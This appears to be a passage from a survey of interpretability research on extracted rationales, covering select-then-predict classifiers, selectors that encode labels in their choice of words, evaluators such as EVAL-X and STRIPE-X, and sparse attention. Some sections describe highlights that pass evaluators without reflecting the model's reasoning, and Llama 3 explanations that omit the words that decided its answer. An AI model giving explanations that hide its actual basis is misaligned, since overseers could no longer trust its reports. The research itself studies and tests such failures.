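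The attribution scores do not have to be faithful to the first classifier, because the highlight explains the last classifier, which reads nothing else. Jain and colleagues could therefore use attention weights, among other methods, although such weights had done hardly better than random scores on FEVER in DeYoung and colleagues' tests. A highlight of randomly chosen words would also be faithful by construction. The last classifier would probably be less accurate with such a highlight, and its accuracy is the only sign in this design that the selection is good. The highlight does not explain the first classifier, so FRESH can't be used to explain an existing full-text model.

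Jain and colleagues compared FRESH with a full-text classifier and with Lei and colleagues' design, using BERT or a closely related model throughout. The cells show average F1 with the better of two selection rules for each method and, for FRESH, the better of two kinds of attribution score.

| Dataset | Share of text kept | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues' design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
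| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Clinical trial abstracts | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Movie Reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

FRESH loses only 0.01 on the long film reviews but 0.09 on the single sentences, which average 17 words. Keeping 20% of a sentence that length leaves three or four words. Keeping 30% of a 728-word film review leaves more than 200, which is long for an explanation.

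For datasets with human highlights, the share of each text kept was the average length of those highlights, rounded to the nearest ten percent. For other datasets, it was 20%. This sparsity was imposed, since every text in a dataset got the same share.

### Setting a target length

Lei and colleagues' length penalty has an awkward property. It always rewards dropping another word, and researchers have to find by trial and error which weight gives which length. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, replace it with a target. Their method selects whole sentences and starts from the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing an input while keeping what is needed to predict something else. For a text X, highlight Z and answer Y, the principle is to minimise

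I(X, Z) − βI(Z, Y),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and β sets the balance. A good highlight carries little information about the text in general and a lot about the answer.

These quantities are hard to compute, so Paranjape and colleagues train with an approximation. The loss is the prediction error from the selected sentences plus a penalty for each sentence in the text. If π is the target share and p is the selector's probability of keeping the sentence, the penalty is proportional to

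p ln(p/π) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − π)).

The penalty is zero when the selection probability p equals the target π. With a target of 0.2, a probability of 0.05 gives a penalty of about 0.09 and a probability of 0.9 gives about 1.15. Because selecting a sentence with high probability adds a large penalty, the selector should do so only if the sentence improves the prediction enough to offset it. Unlike a plain length penalty, this penalty also increases when the probabilities fall below the target.

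On BoolQ, the control held the selector close to its target of 20%, and it kept 22% of sentences on average. A selector with a plain length penalty that switches off below the same target kept only 4%. The task and target were the same, so the fivefold difference came from the form of the penalty. For the final comparison of accuracy, Paranjape and colleagues made every model keep exactly the target share.

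| Dataset | Share of sentences kept | Full text | Selected sentences | Human highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 20% | 89.5 | 84.7 | 91.8 |
| MultiRC | 25% | 66.8 | 62.1 | 76.6 |
| Movie Reviews | 40% | 91.0 | 84.0 | 97.0 |
| BoolQ | 20% | 65.6 | 65.2 | 85.9 |
| Evidence Inference | 20% | 52.1 | 46.3 | 71.7 |

The scores are F1 out of 100. Predictions from the selected sentences always score lower than predictions from the full text, by 0.4 to 7 points. When Paranjape and colleagues varied the target highlight length on FEVER, longer highlights gave better predictions but agreed less with human highlights.

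The model in the last column, which trained and tested on human highlights alone, beat the full-text model on all five datasets. Short inputs are therefore not inherently worse for prediction, and much of the performance lost to sparsity seems to come from selecting the wrong sentences. The comparison somewhat favors the human-highlight model, since people choose evidence with the correct answer in mind. Training the selector on human highlights for a quarter of the examples raised the score to 88.8 on FEVER and 66.4 on MultiRC, almost the full-text level, but barely helped on Evidence Inference.

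Because the predictor reads only the highlight, anyone can see what text it had when it made an error. In one case, the model classified a negative review of the sequel to the film *Babe* as positive. The highlight contained praise for the first film and a mention of the sequel's good press. In another, the model accepted the claim that "unforced labor" is a reason for human trafficking, based on a passage about forced labour. Paranjape and colleagues suggest that it probably treated "unforced" and "forced" as equivalent. This is plausible, but the highlight alone can't confirm how the predictor used the passage.

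*SPECTRA* (Guerreiro and Martins, 2021) controls length more strictly, with a hard limit on the share of the text the selector can keep. It also replaces random draws with a calculation that gives the same highlight every time, which makes training more stable.

### Short, accurate and spurious

The usual training objective rewards whatever predicts the answer. For a highlight Z and answer Y, it amounts to maximising the mutual information

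I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer beforehand and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the highlight. Words can reduce uncertainty without being the reason for the answer.

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) give an example using beer reviews in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* The task is to predict a beer's appearance rating, which should depend on comments about appearance. Praise for the taste also predicts a high appearance rating, because a good brewery tends to make beer that both looks and tastes good. In their numerical example, half of all beers come from a good brand. Each aspect has a 90% chance of good comments if the brand is good and a 10% chance otherwise. The appearance rating is good 90% of the time when the comments on appearance are good, and 10% of the time when they are bad.

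If the selector keeps only a favourable comment about taste, the chance that the appearance comments are also favourable is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The chance of a good appearance rating is then 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1, or about 76%, compared with 50% if the selector keeps irrelevant words. The mutual information with the appearance rating is about 0.53 bits for the appearance comments, 0.20 for the taste comments and zero for irrelevant words. The objective is therefore highest for the appearance comments, but a selector that starts from irrelevant words also improves its score by moving to the taste comments, and training may leave it stuck there.

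In one review that Liu and colleagues show, Lei and colleagues' method selected about 10% of the text, all of it about a wheat beer's taste, and correctly predicted a positive rating for appearance. The highlight was faithful in the sense of the guarantee, since the predictor had read only those words, but taste is a bad reason for an appearance rating. A reader can notice this by comparing the highlight with the aspect being rated, but not by relying on the highlight's brevity and the model's accuracy.

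Lei and colleagues knew that the ratings for different aspects were correlated, at 63.5% on average, and trained their selectors on reviews chosen to weaken that correlation. Their high scores for selecting words from the right sentences therefore depended partly on cleaning the data. Cleaning may not always be enough. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) is subtitled "The Risk of Spurious Correlations in Even Clean Datasets".

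The 2024 paper proposes looking at the text outside the highlight. Removing the comments on taste should not change the probability of a good rating if the comments on appearance are still there, but removing the comments on appearance should change it. The new objective therefore selects the words whose removal changes the prediction most, which is similar to comprehensiveness. With highlights covering about 10% of the text, it raised the F1 score for overlap with human highlights for palate from 52.4 to 63.5 out of 100.

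The predictor in this method trains on full texts and on texts without the highlight, never on the highlight alone. Because the highlight no longer limits what the predictor reads, the method does not guarantee faithfulness by construction. The selection may be better, but its faithfulness would have to be tested like that of any other highlight.

The group's 2025 paper identifies diminishing returns as another weakness of mutual information. In "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much", either half shows that the review is positive. Once the selector has one half, finding the other hardly improves the prediction, so the rest of the highlight can fill up with irrelevant words. To check this on real reviews, Liu and colleagues replaced some words in human highlights with random words from elsewhere in the same review. Accuracy rose with the share of original highlighted words,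 but much more slowly once that share passed about 60%.

In their comparison of methods, the standard method, using BERT and selecting 10% of each review, predicted appearance ratings with 91.5% accuracy, but only 40% of the words it selected were ones that people had marked. The human-marked reviews for appearance consist of 923 positive and 13 negative ones, so if the accuracy was measured on these, always answering "positive" would score 98.6%. Even so, a short selection and respectable accuracy do not ensure that most of the selected words are relevant.

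Another method from Liu and colleagues selects words that produce a large internal response in the predictor, measured by the length of the vector it computes from them. Words unlike any the network has learned to use should produce a short vector. The share of selected words that people had marked rose from 40% to 79.7%, with 93.5% accuracy. The predictor still reads only the highlight, so this method keeps the guarantee.

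### Whether the shortest highlights help readers

Researchers usually justify short highlights by saying that people find them easier to understand. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this with LimitedInk, a select-then-predict model that can produce highlights of any chosen length. Its selector picks the top k words in context rather than one by one, to avoid choosing "life-affirming" without the "not" before it. One penalty discourages scattered words, and another sorts the mask values and pushes them towards zeros followed by exactly k ones.

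Shen and colleagues trained five versions of their model on each of five ERASER datasets, keeping 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the text. The best version matched or beat a full-text classifier on four datasets and was 0.01 behind on Movie Reviews. The best version kept 50% of the text on three datasets, 40% on FEVER and 30% on BoolQ.

For the study with people, they took 100 film reviews that the model had classified correctly and made highlights of all five lengths. They also made random selections with the same number of words and a similar number of fragments. Participants saw only the selected words, separated by ellipses of random length so that they could not infer the review's length. They guessed whether the review was positive or negative and rated their confidence. Nobody saw the same review twice, since a second highlight could have revealed more of it. In total, 110 people completed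 1,169 assignments of five reviews each.

When people saw only 10% of the text, they guessed the model's label with an accuracy of 0.61 from LimitedInk's highlights and 0.63 from random words. Longer highlights did better. The table gives F1 for people's guesses, separately for negative and positive reviews.

| Share of text shown | Negative: LimitedInk | Negative: random | Positive: LimitedInk | Positive: random |
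|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Understanding began to level off at around 40%, while most earlier studies of the same reviews had used 10–30%. The difference between 0.61 and 0.63 is too small to show that random words are better. Shen and colleagues report a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02), but that test compares the average label people chose, not how often they were right. It is safer to conclude that the shortest highlights gave readers no measurable help. Shen and colleagues point out that the study covers only one dataset and one model.

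Jain and colleagues' smaller study of the same kind of reviews fits this pattern. With 30% of the text in one continuous block, people classified 92% of reviews correctly from FRESH highlights and 84% from random blocks. With scattered words, the figures were 87% and 65%. Film reviews tend to repeat their verdict, so even a random block often includes it. On MultiRC, where the evidence is more specific, people were correct 69% of the time with FRESH blocks, 65% with random blocks and 87% with human highlights.

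These experiments measure how useful a highlight is to readers, not how faithful it is. LimitedInk's predictor read only the selected 10% of words, whether or not people could make sense of them. Since the model had classified all 100 reviews correctly, it may even have been using something in those words that people couldn't recognize. Lengthening the highlight to 40% helps readers, but the design then guarantees less, because the predictor could have used any of four times as many words.

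## Selectors whose choice of words gives away the label

Suppose a selector classifies a film review, then highlights a full stop if the review is positive and a comma if it is negative. The predictor has learned which label each mark stands for, so it predicts the right label whenever the selector has classified the review correctly. The guarantee of select-then-predict training holds, because the predictor receives only the single highlighted token. But a reader cannot tell from a full stop why the review was classified as positive.

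*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to illustrate label encoding. Besides using punctuation, a selector can encode the label in the position or number of the words it selects.

### One pixel per digit

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found such a code in L2X, an existing method that trains a selector and a predictor together. When L2X was used to recognise handwritten digits in 784-pixel images, its predictor received only one pixel of each image but still identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. A model that received whole images reached 97.8%. One pixel's brightness isn't enough to identify a digit that reliably, but the selector can recognise the digit first and then pick a pixel whose position stands for it.

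Jethani and colleagues tried limits of 1, 5, 15, 50, 100 and 200 pixels and kept the smallest one that left accuracy within 5% of the whole-image model's. This is a sensible way to look for a short explanation, but with L2X it led to a selector that encoded the label in its choice of pixels.

Two of their lemmas show why. They apply to a selector and a predictor that train together to maximise

log q(y | selected features) − λR(number of selected features),

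where q is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label y, R is a penalty that grows with every selected feature, and λ sets its weight. The features are pixels or words, and a blank marks each feature that the selector drops.

The first lemma states that if the input fully determines the label and there are no more classes than features, the best possible solution selects at most one feature. The selector can assign each class its own feature, and the predictor only has to learn which feature stands for which class. Its predictions are then perfect, so selecting a second feature could only add to the penalty.

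A related lemma covers uncertain labels, where the selector has to encode a probability as well as a class. In a 145-word review, there are 146 ways to select at most one word and 10,586 ways to select at most two, so a selection of at most two words could encode more than ten thousand levels of confidence.

Pressure for sparsity can cause unfaithfulness. Suppose the verdict of a review depends on five words and the penalty is λ per selected word. Selecting all five incurs a penalty of 5λ, while a code that signals the label by selecting one word or none incurs at most λ. Both give perfect predictions and would have equal loss without the penalty, but any positive λ makes the code's loss lower. A hard limit on length can have the same effect, because a code fits within a limit that is too tight for the real evidence.

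The lemma describes the best solution, which training may never reach. Lei and colleagues' selectors took most of their words from sentences about the right aspect of the beer, although a selector that only encoded the label could have taken them from any sentence.

### Leaving out what decides which evidence matters

The second lemma concerns features that only determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues' example is predicting death among patients with chest pain. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, a heart scan is the informative test. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can give the predictor the heart scan for some patients and the X-ray for others, without ever including troponin. The predictor can then infer the troponin result from which image it receives.

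The lemma assumes that the label comes from a decision tree in which each leaf uses a different set of features. If the penalty grows with the length of the selection, the best solution drops every feature that appears only where the tree splits. The proof compares a selector that keeps all the features on the path with one that keeps only those at the leaf. The predictions are equally good because the features at the leaf identify the path, but the second selector has a smaller penalty.

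In tests on synthetic data with 11 numerical features, the sign of one feature controlled which others determined the label. That feature therefore mattered in every case, but L2X selected it in only 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset, and a similar method called INVASE selected it in 38% to 47%.

In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) prove a more general result that does not require different sets of features at the end points. Suppose a café's profit depends on sales of hot drinks in cold weather and iced drinks in warm weather. The selector can drop the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can learn to treat the blank as "warm". Some solution of this kind scores better than the intended one and leaves out the temperature at least as often as the more common kind of weather occurs, which means at least half the time if the two kinds are equally likely.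 The theorem proves only that such a solution exists, but in their experiments INVASE left out the deciding feature about 49% of the time and L2X about 42%.

They fix this by filling the gaps with random values drawn from the data instead of a fixed blank. The predictor then can't easily distinguish real values from filled ones, so a gap no longer works as a signal. With this change, the selector found the deciding feature in a median of 100% of cases.

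### Signs of codes in text

Jethani and colleagues experiment on images and synthetic data. Ellinson and colleagues use both kinds of data, as well as tables of financial and genetic measurements. The evidence from text is more indirect.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) trained Lei and colleagues' model on the appearance ratings of beers, with penalties for selecting more than 20% of the words or more than three separate pieces. The model tended to select colour words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". Most reviews of a beer's appearance start with its colour, so the paper treats this as a sign that the selector had settled on a trivial pattern. This evidence is not conclusive, since colour is part of appearance and some colours may go with better ratings.

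*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* shows a beer review in which the same model selected only a full stop and correctly predicted a positive rating, though the example was picked for effect, according to the paper. The paper also reports training a predictor on fragments, 10% of each review, that a selector chose without regard to the label. This predictor reached about 95% accuracy on its training reviews, while a predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments. The high accuracy did not carry over to new reviews, so it looks more like memorisation than a working code, but it shows that training can reward a selector for meaningless choices.

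To look for such patterns, the paper trains a second selector, called the attacker, to find words in each review that make the predictor give the wrong answer. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can succeed by picking full stops from negative reviews. The attacker succeeded very often against the standard model, but it could also succeed by finding real praise in a mostly negative review, so its success does not prove that there is a code. The proposed fix is to train the predictor to be undecided about whatever the attacker selects. For appearance ratings, with about 10% of the text selected, this raised the F1 score for overlap with human highlights from 48.8 to 57.8 out of 100.

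In their paper on social attribution, Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation a Trojan explanation if it carries information in a way its readers would not expect. They list three ways a highlight can do this. The position of the selected words may encode the label, arbitrary tokens such as commas may stand for classes, or the absence of evidence for every other class may point to the remaining one.

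They tested for the first two by training separate classifiers to guess a model's decision. One classifier received only the selector's mask, without any words. The other received only the highlighted text's length and its counts of capital letters and several punctuation marks. For comparison, they also guessed the decision from the same features of the full text. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses for Lei and colleagues' design and for FRESH, which trains its selector and final predictor separately.

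| Dataset | Random guess | Mask: Lei | Mask: FRESH | Counts in full text | Counts in highlight: Lei | Counts in highlight: FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 25.0 | 41.4 | 35.4 | 41.4 | 46.8 | 43.3 |
| Film reviews | 50.0 | 69.1 | 54.2 | 51.2 | 57.8 | 52.5 |
| Electronics reviews | 50.0 | 60.8 | 58.4 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 57.7 |

Random guessing is a weak baseline for the mask results, because a mask is as long as its text, and length alone may help to predict a topic. The counts allow a fairer comparison. Highlights from Lei and colleagues' design were 4.0 to 6.6 percentage points more revealing than the full text, and those from FRESH were 1.2 to 1.9 points more. This fits the idea that joint training encourages codes, though the evidence comes from only three datasets. Jacovi and Goldberg stress that the experiment shows only that nothing in the design stops the predictors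 from using these signals, not that they did use them.

A code can also look like a good explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who was "disappointed" that a film about the history of Iran was so short. A selector might classify the review as negative because of a learned association with "Iran", but highlight "disappointed" for the predictor because people tend to highlight words like that. The predictor then gives the expected answer. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the prediction, but nobody could tell this from the highlight.

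### Predicting first

Jacovi and Goldberg's remedy, predict-select-verify, reverses the order of the steps. A predictor first classifies the full text. A selector then looks for a highlight, and the predictor must give the same answer from the highlight alone. The decision comes first, so the choice of highlight cannot influence it. Accuracy does not drop either.

The new design guarantees less. The predictor reads the whole text, so words outside the highlight may also influence its decision. The highlight only has to support that decision, and many different highlights may pass the check. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore look for contrastive ones, which help to explain why the model chose one class rather than another.

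### The EVAL-X test

Jethani and colleagues evaluate the highlights with an independent model, EVAL-X. They train it with the correct labels on inputs from which features have been removed at random, half of them on average. Because the removal is random, the pattern of missing features contains no information about the label, so EVAL-X cannot learn a code from it and instead learns to predict the label from the content of whatever features remain. They then give it the highlights and compare its accuracy with that of the original predictor. Retraining a model on the highlights, as the ROAR procedure does, would not work because the new model could learn the code too.

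A method called REAL-X uses the same idea to train selectors. The predictor learns from random selections, and the selector has to find features that are useful to that predictor. These are the results for the handwritten digits.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same selections |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

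With ten digits, 11.4% is close to guessing, so L2X's pixels were almost useless to a model that had not learned the code. REAL-X also did best on chest X-rays. Two radiologists ranked four methods' selections on 50 images, giving REAL-X an average rank of 1.08 (1 is best) and L2X 3.57.

Hsia and colleagues then showed that highlights can pass the test without explaining the model. They used the long film reviews from ERASER and a classifier with 92.5% accuracy. For every word in the training reviews, they divided its frequency under one label by its frequency under the other. For each prediction, they highlighted the words in the review with the highest ratios for the predicted label. The highlights used nothing from the classifier except that label.

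| Words highlighted | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 20 | 89.4% |
| 50 | 91.7% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

Hsia and colleagues count a highlight as detected if EVAL-X's accuracy is more than 10% below the classifier's. By this rule, the test detects highlights of one and five words but misses those of ten or more.

These highlights are more informative than a highlighted full stop, because words that are common in positive reviews are evidence that a review is positive. EVAL-X is right to count them as evidence. But the highlights don't depend on how the classifier reached its prediction, so two classifiers that made the same prediction for different reasons would get identical highlights. EVAL-X tests whether the words predict the label, not whether the classifier used them.

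With access to the evaluator, EVAL-X, Hsia and colleagues' second method searches the review for any single word that makes EVAL-X predict the same label as the classifier. EVAL-X's accuracy then equals the classifier's with the sparsest possible highlight. The same kind of search could satisfy the verification step of predict-select-verify. When Hsia and colleagues had no access to EVAL-X, they trained four imitations of it on the same data and combined their votes. EVAL-X's accuracy was then 80.0% with ten words and 91.0% with 100.

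### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn the intuition behind these examples into a definition. A highlight encodes if someone who already knows the highlighted words and their positions in the text would learn more about the label from being told that the selector chose exactly those words. Formally, let x_v be the values of the features in a set v, and let E_v be 1 if the selector chose v and 0 otherwise. A method encodes if, for some highlights that it produces, the label y and E_v are not independent given x_v.

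One example has three fair coins, a, b and c. If c is heads, the label has a 90% chance of matching a. If c is tails, it has a 90% chance of matching b. A selector that shows a when c is heads and b when c is tails always shows the coin that the label tends to match. Someone who sees only that a is heads should give the label a 70% chance of being heads, because the label depends on a only half the time. Someone who also knows that the selector chose a can work out that c is heads, even though c isn't shown, and should say 90%.

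Any score based only on the features outside the highlight will miss this. As Puli and colleagues define them, ROAR and an evaluation based on FRESH give the best score when the remaining features carry no information about the label. In the coin example, if the selector shows a, then b is irrelevant and c by itself does not make heads or tails more likely, so both evaluations give an encoding highlight a perfect score.

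EVAL-X does better, but not when highlights have to be short. Puli and colleagues prove that a highlight with the best possible EVAL-X score does not encode. In the coin example, a highlight needs two coins to reach that score, c and whichever of a and b matters. If the limit is one coin, the selector that encodes scores best. The table gives the average logarithm of the probability that an ideal evaluator would assign to the correct label, so higher is better.

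| Coins shown | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, and whichever of a and b matters | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Whichever of a and b matters | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always a | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always c | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |

REAL-X trains against the same kind of evaluator and has the same weakness. In Jethani and colleagues' synthetic data, where it could select as many features as it needed, it found the deciding feature every time. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one feature, it made the encoding choice for at least 80% of inputs on simulated data much like the coins. In a similar task with pictures of cats and dogs, where it could show one patch out of four, it made the encoding choice every time.

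STRIPE-X, the score in the last column, adds a penalty to EVAL-X:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × I(E_v; y | x_v).

Here, I is the mutual information between the selection and the label once the highlighted values are known, averaged over the highlights. It is zero if the method does not encode. In the coin example, I is about 0.10. Puli and colleagues set α to 20, which gives the −2.48 in the table. They prove that, for any encoding method and any non-encoding one, the non-encoding method scores better if α is large enough.

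A method that does not encode should never score lower than guessing from how common each label is, so a score below that threshold indicates encoding. For two equally common labels, the threshold is −0.69. In practice, other trained models have to estimate both parts of the score, and a large α magnifies their errors.

### Highlights written by a language model

Puli and colleagues used STRIPE-X to test highlights from Llama 3, a 2024 language model from Meta. They built short reviews from a template. Each review described the writer's day with one adjective and a movie with another, and ended with either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". The ending therefore decided which adjective applied to the movie. The prompt told Llama 3 to classify the review's sentiment and select a few words that had been important, including every word on which it had based the selection.

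The highlights scored −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69. In one review, the day was "resplendent" and the movie "hollow". Llama 3 highlighted only "hollow" with the plain ending and only "resplendent" with the reversal. On more than 70% of the reviews, it marked the adjective that described the movie but, as in the troponin case, left out the ending that determined which adjective it marked.

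The reviews are artificial, and the score covers only the five most common selections. But the finding does not depend on the estimated score, because the omission is easy to see in the highlights. Including the ending would have lengthened a one-word highlight to four or six words. The prompt's request for only "a few words" may have contributed here too, but Puli and colleagues did not test a prompt without that request.

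## Sparse attention in text classifiers

A separate selector is hard to train and can learn to encode the label. Some researchers instead use the classifier's own attention weights to select words. If most of the weights are exactly zero, the words with non-zero weights look like a highlight.

### Why people read attention as explanation

In the classifiers that researchers studied most, an encoder turns the n words of a text into n internal states, h₁ to hₙ, one for each position. The attention mechanism scores each state, and another function turns the scores into weights a₁ to aₙ, which are never negative and add up to 1. The classifier then predicts from the weighted average

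c = a₁h₁ + … + aₙhₙ.

The classifier already computes attention weights for every prediction, and a heatmap of them often looks sensible. But if it labels a film review negative and most of the weight is on "waste", that does not necessarily mean "waste" was the reason for the label.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this reading on a BiLSTM, a network that processes a text word by word in both directions. The weights agreed only weakly with two standard measures of word importance, and very different weights often gave almost the same prediction. In one negative review, moving the attention from "waste" to "was" left the output at 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this proved less than it seemed to, because Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text without changing the part of the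 network that computes them. An average film review has 179 weights that can be adjusted to preserve a single output. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to make the same predictions with different weights, they succeeded, but the results were less extreme. They also gave the weights to a simpler model that processes each word alone. On film reviews, its F1 score was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to differ, so the original weights contained information about which words matter. They concluded that attention may still give plausible explanations, but that anyone seeking the one faithful explanation should be cautious.

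If a single word has most of the attention weight, moving that weight to other words should change the prediction. Jain and Wallace found only a weak trend in this direction. Every dataset had many texts in which one word had a high weight but a very different set of weights gave effectively the same output. The clearest exception was hospital discharge summaries that the model classified as showing diabetes. Changing the weights there changed the prediction, probably because a few words are near-certain signs of the disease. Concentrated weights were therefore informative where the model plausibly depended on a few words.

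### From softmax to sparsemax and sparsegen

Those weights could be concentrated but never zero, because the usual function for computing them is softmax. For scores z₁ to zₙ, it sets

aᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)),

and an exponential is always positive. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed choosing the weights that are closest to the scores. Among all weights that are non-negative and add up to 1, sparsemax picks those that minimise

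(a₁ − z₁)² + … + (aₙ − zₙ)².

Sparsemax subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces negative results with zero. The threshold is set so that the resulting weights add up to 1. For three words with scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, softmax gives weights of about 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18. Under sparsemax, only the first two words keep a nonzero weight, so the threshold is (1.0 + 0.8 − 1)/2 = 0.4. The third score is below this threshold, and the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

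Martins and Astudillo suggested that exact zeros could make a model more interpretable by showing which inputs may be relevant to a decision. On a task with pairs of sentences, their sparse model performed about as well as one with softmax.

Sparsemax has no setting for how sparse the weights should be. *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax* (Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues, 2018) adds one in sparsegen, which subtracts λ(a₁² + … + aₙ²) from the quantity that sparsemax minimises, where λ is any number below 1. A positive λ favours large weights, which pushes the others towards zero. This is equivalent to dividing every score by 1 − λ and then applying sparsemax, so a larger λ gives sparser weights.

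| λ | Weights for scores 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1 |
|---|---|
| −3 | 0.425, 0.375, 0.2 |
| 0 (sparsemax) | 0.6, 0.4, 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.7, 0.3, 0 |
| 0.8 | 1, 0, 0 |

The researcher chooses λ, so much of the sparsity is imposed, although the number of non-zero weights still varies from text to text.

### Sparse weights on mixed states

Sparse attention assigns weights to internal states, which can mix information from many words, as in BERT. In "not good", the state at the position of "good" already includes information from "not". A classifier could give that state a weight of 1 and the state for "not" a weight of 0, so that only "good" is highlighted, yet still classify the text as negative because of "not".

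Jain and Wallace suspected this kind of mixing, and one of their comparisons supports that suspicion. They measured agreement between attention and gradients with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, τ was 0.37 with the BiLSTM but about 0.65 with an encoder that processes each word separately.

Meister and colleagues examined whether sparse weights solve the problem. They trained BiLSTMs and two-layer Transformers on three two-class tasks, using long film reviews (IMDb), single sentences from film reviews (SST), and newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball (20News). They measured each word's importance with gradients and with leave-one-out, which deletes the word and records the change in the prediction.

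They first measured how many words influence each state. The table gives the average normalised entropy of that influence, where 1 means that every word has equal influence.

| Model | IMDb | 20News | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, softmax | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| BiLSTM, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

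In a 179-word review, an entropy of 0.71 could mean that about 40 words share the influence equally, or that one word has 42% of it and the other 178 share the rest. The table therefore doesn't rule out a dominant word behind each state, but even then more than half of the influence would come from the other words.

Meister and colleagues found more evidence of mixing when they forced the attention weights away from their original values. A BiLSTM that started from the trained network's parameters fell to 76% accuracy on IMDb, while a newly trained one whose attention weights differed just as much from the original reached the usual 90%. They infer that the new network had moved information to other states, and that a state's contents are therefore not tied to the word at its position.

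They then computed the average correlation between the attention weights and the gradient-based importance of the words and of the states.

| Model | Words: IMDb | Words: 20News | Words: SST | States: IMDb | States: 20News | States: SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, softmax | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BiLSTM, sparsemax | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
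| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

Sparse attention in the BiLSTM identified almost perfectly which hidden states mattered, partly because a state with zero weight adds nothing to the weighted average. It was much less reliable at identifying which words mattered, which is what a highlight is supposed to show.

When Meister and colleagues varied λ on IMDb, the correlation between attention and word importance fell as attention became sparser. The evidence for a general decline is weaker. In the table, sparsemax had a lower correlation with word importance than softmax in four of six comparisons, and a lower correlation with leave-one-out importance in three of six. It is safer to conclude that sparse weights did not reliably make attention match the influential words more closely.

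Meister and colleagues suggest that sparsity may lead a network to spread information over more states. Their entropy figures give this little support, because sparsemax had slightly lower entropy than softmax in five of six cases. They also used the 20News dataset, which Wiegreffe and Pinter had dropped from their own tests because a model with equal attention weights did almost as well there (an F1 score of 0.934, against 0.942). This makes 20News a questionable choice, since attention can explain little about a model that hardly depends on it.

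### An unresolved contradiction

Meister and colleagues also looked at whether sparser attention goes with fewer influential words. The correlation between λ and the entropy of word importance was negative for every model and dataset, from −0.41 to −0.94. They define a larger λ as sparser, which agrees with the formula for sparsegen, so a negative correlation means that entropy falls, and influence becomes more concentrated, as attention gets sparser. Yet they conclude that entropy rises. The published conference version has the same definition, negative figures and conclusion.

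The confusion may be connected with a sentence in Laha and colleagues' paper that reverses the two extremes of λ. It describes the weights as becoming equal as λ approaches 1, contrary to the paper's own formula. If Meister and colleagues had used λ in that reversed sense, their conclusion about entropy would be right, but the correlation on IMDb would rise instead of falling, so neither direction of λ fits both of their statements.

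The comparison of softmax and sparsemax on IMDb doesn't involve λ, and with gradients it also shows a fall, which favours the standard direction. That comparison is not enough to settle the question, so this result can't support an argument for or against sparse attention. Whichever sign is right, the entropy of word importance stayed high at every setting tested, so sparse attention never came with a small set of influential words.

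### Sparse attention as a message

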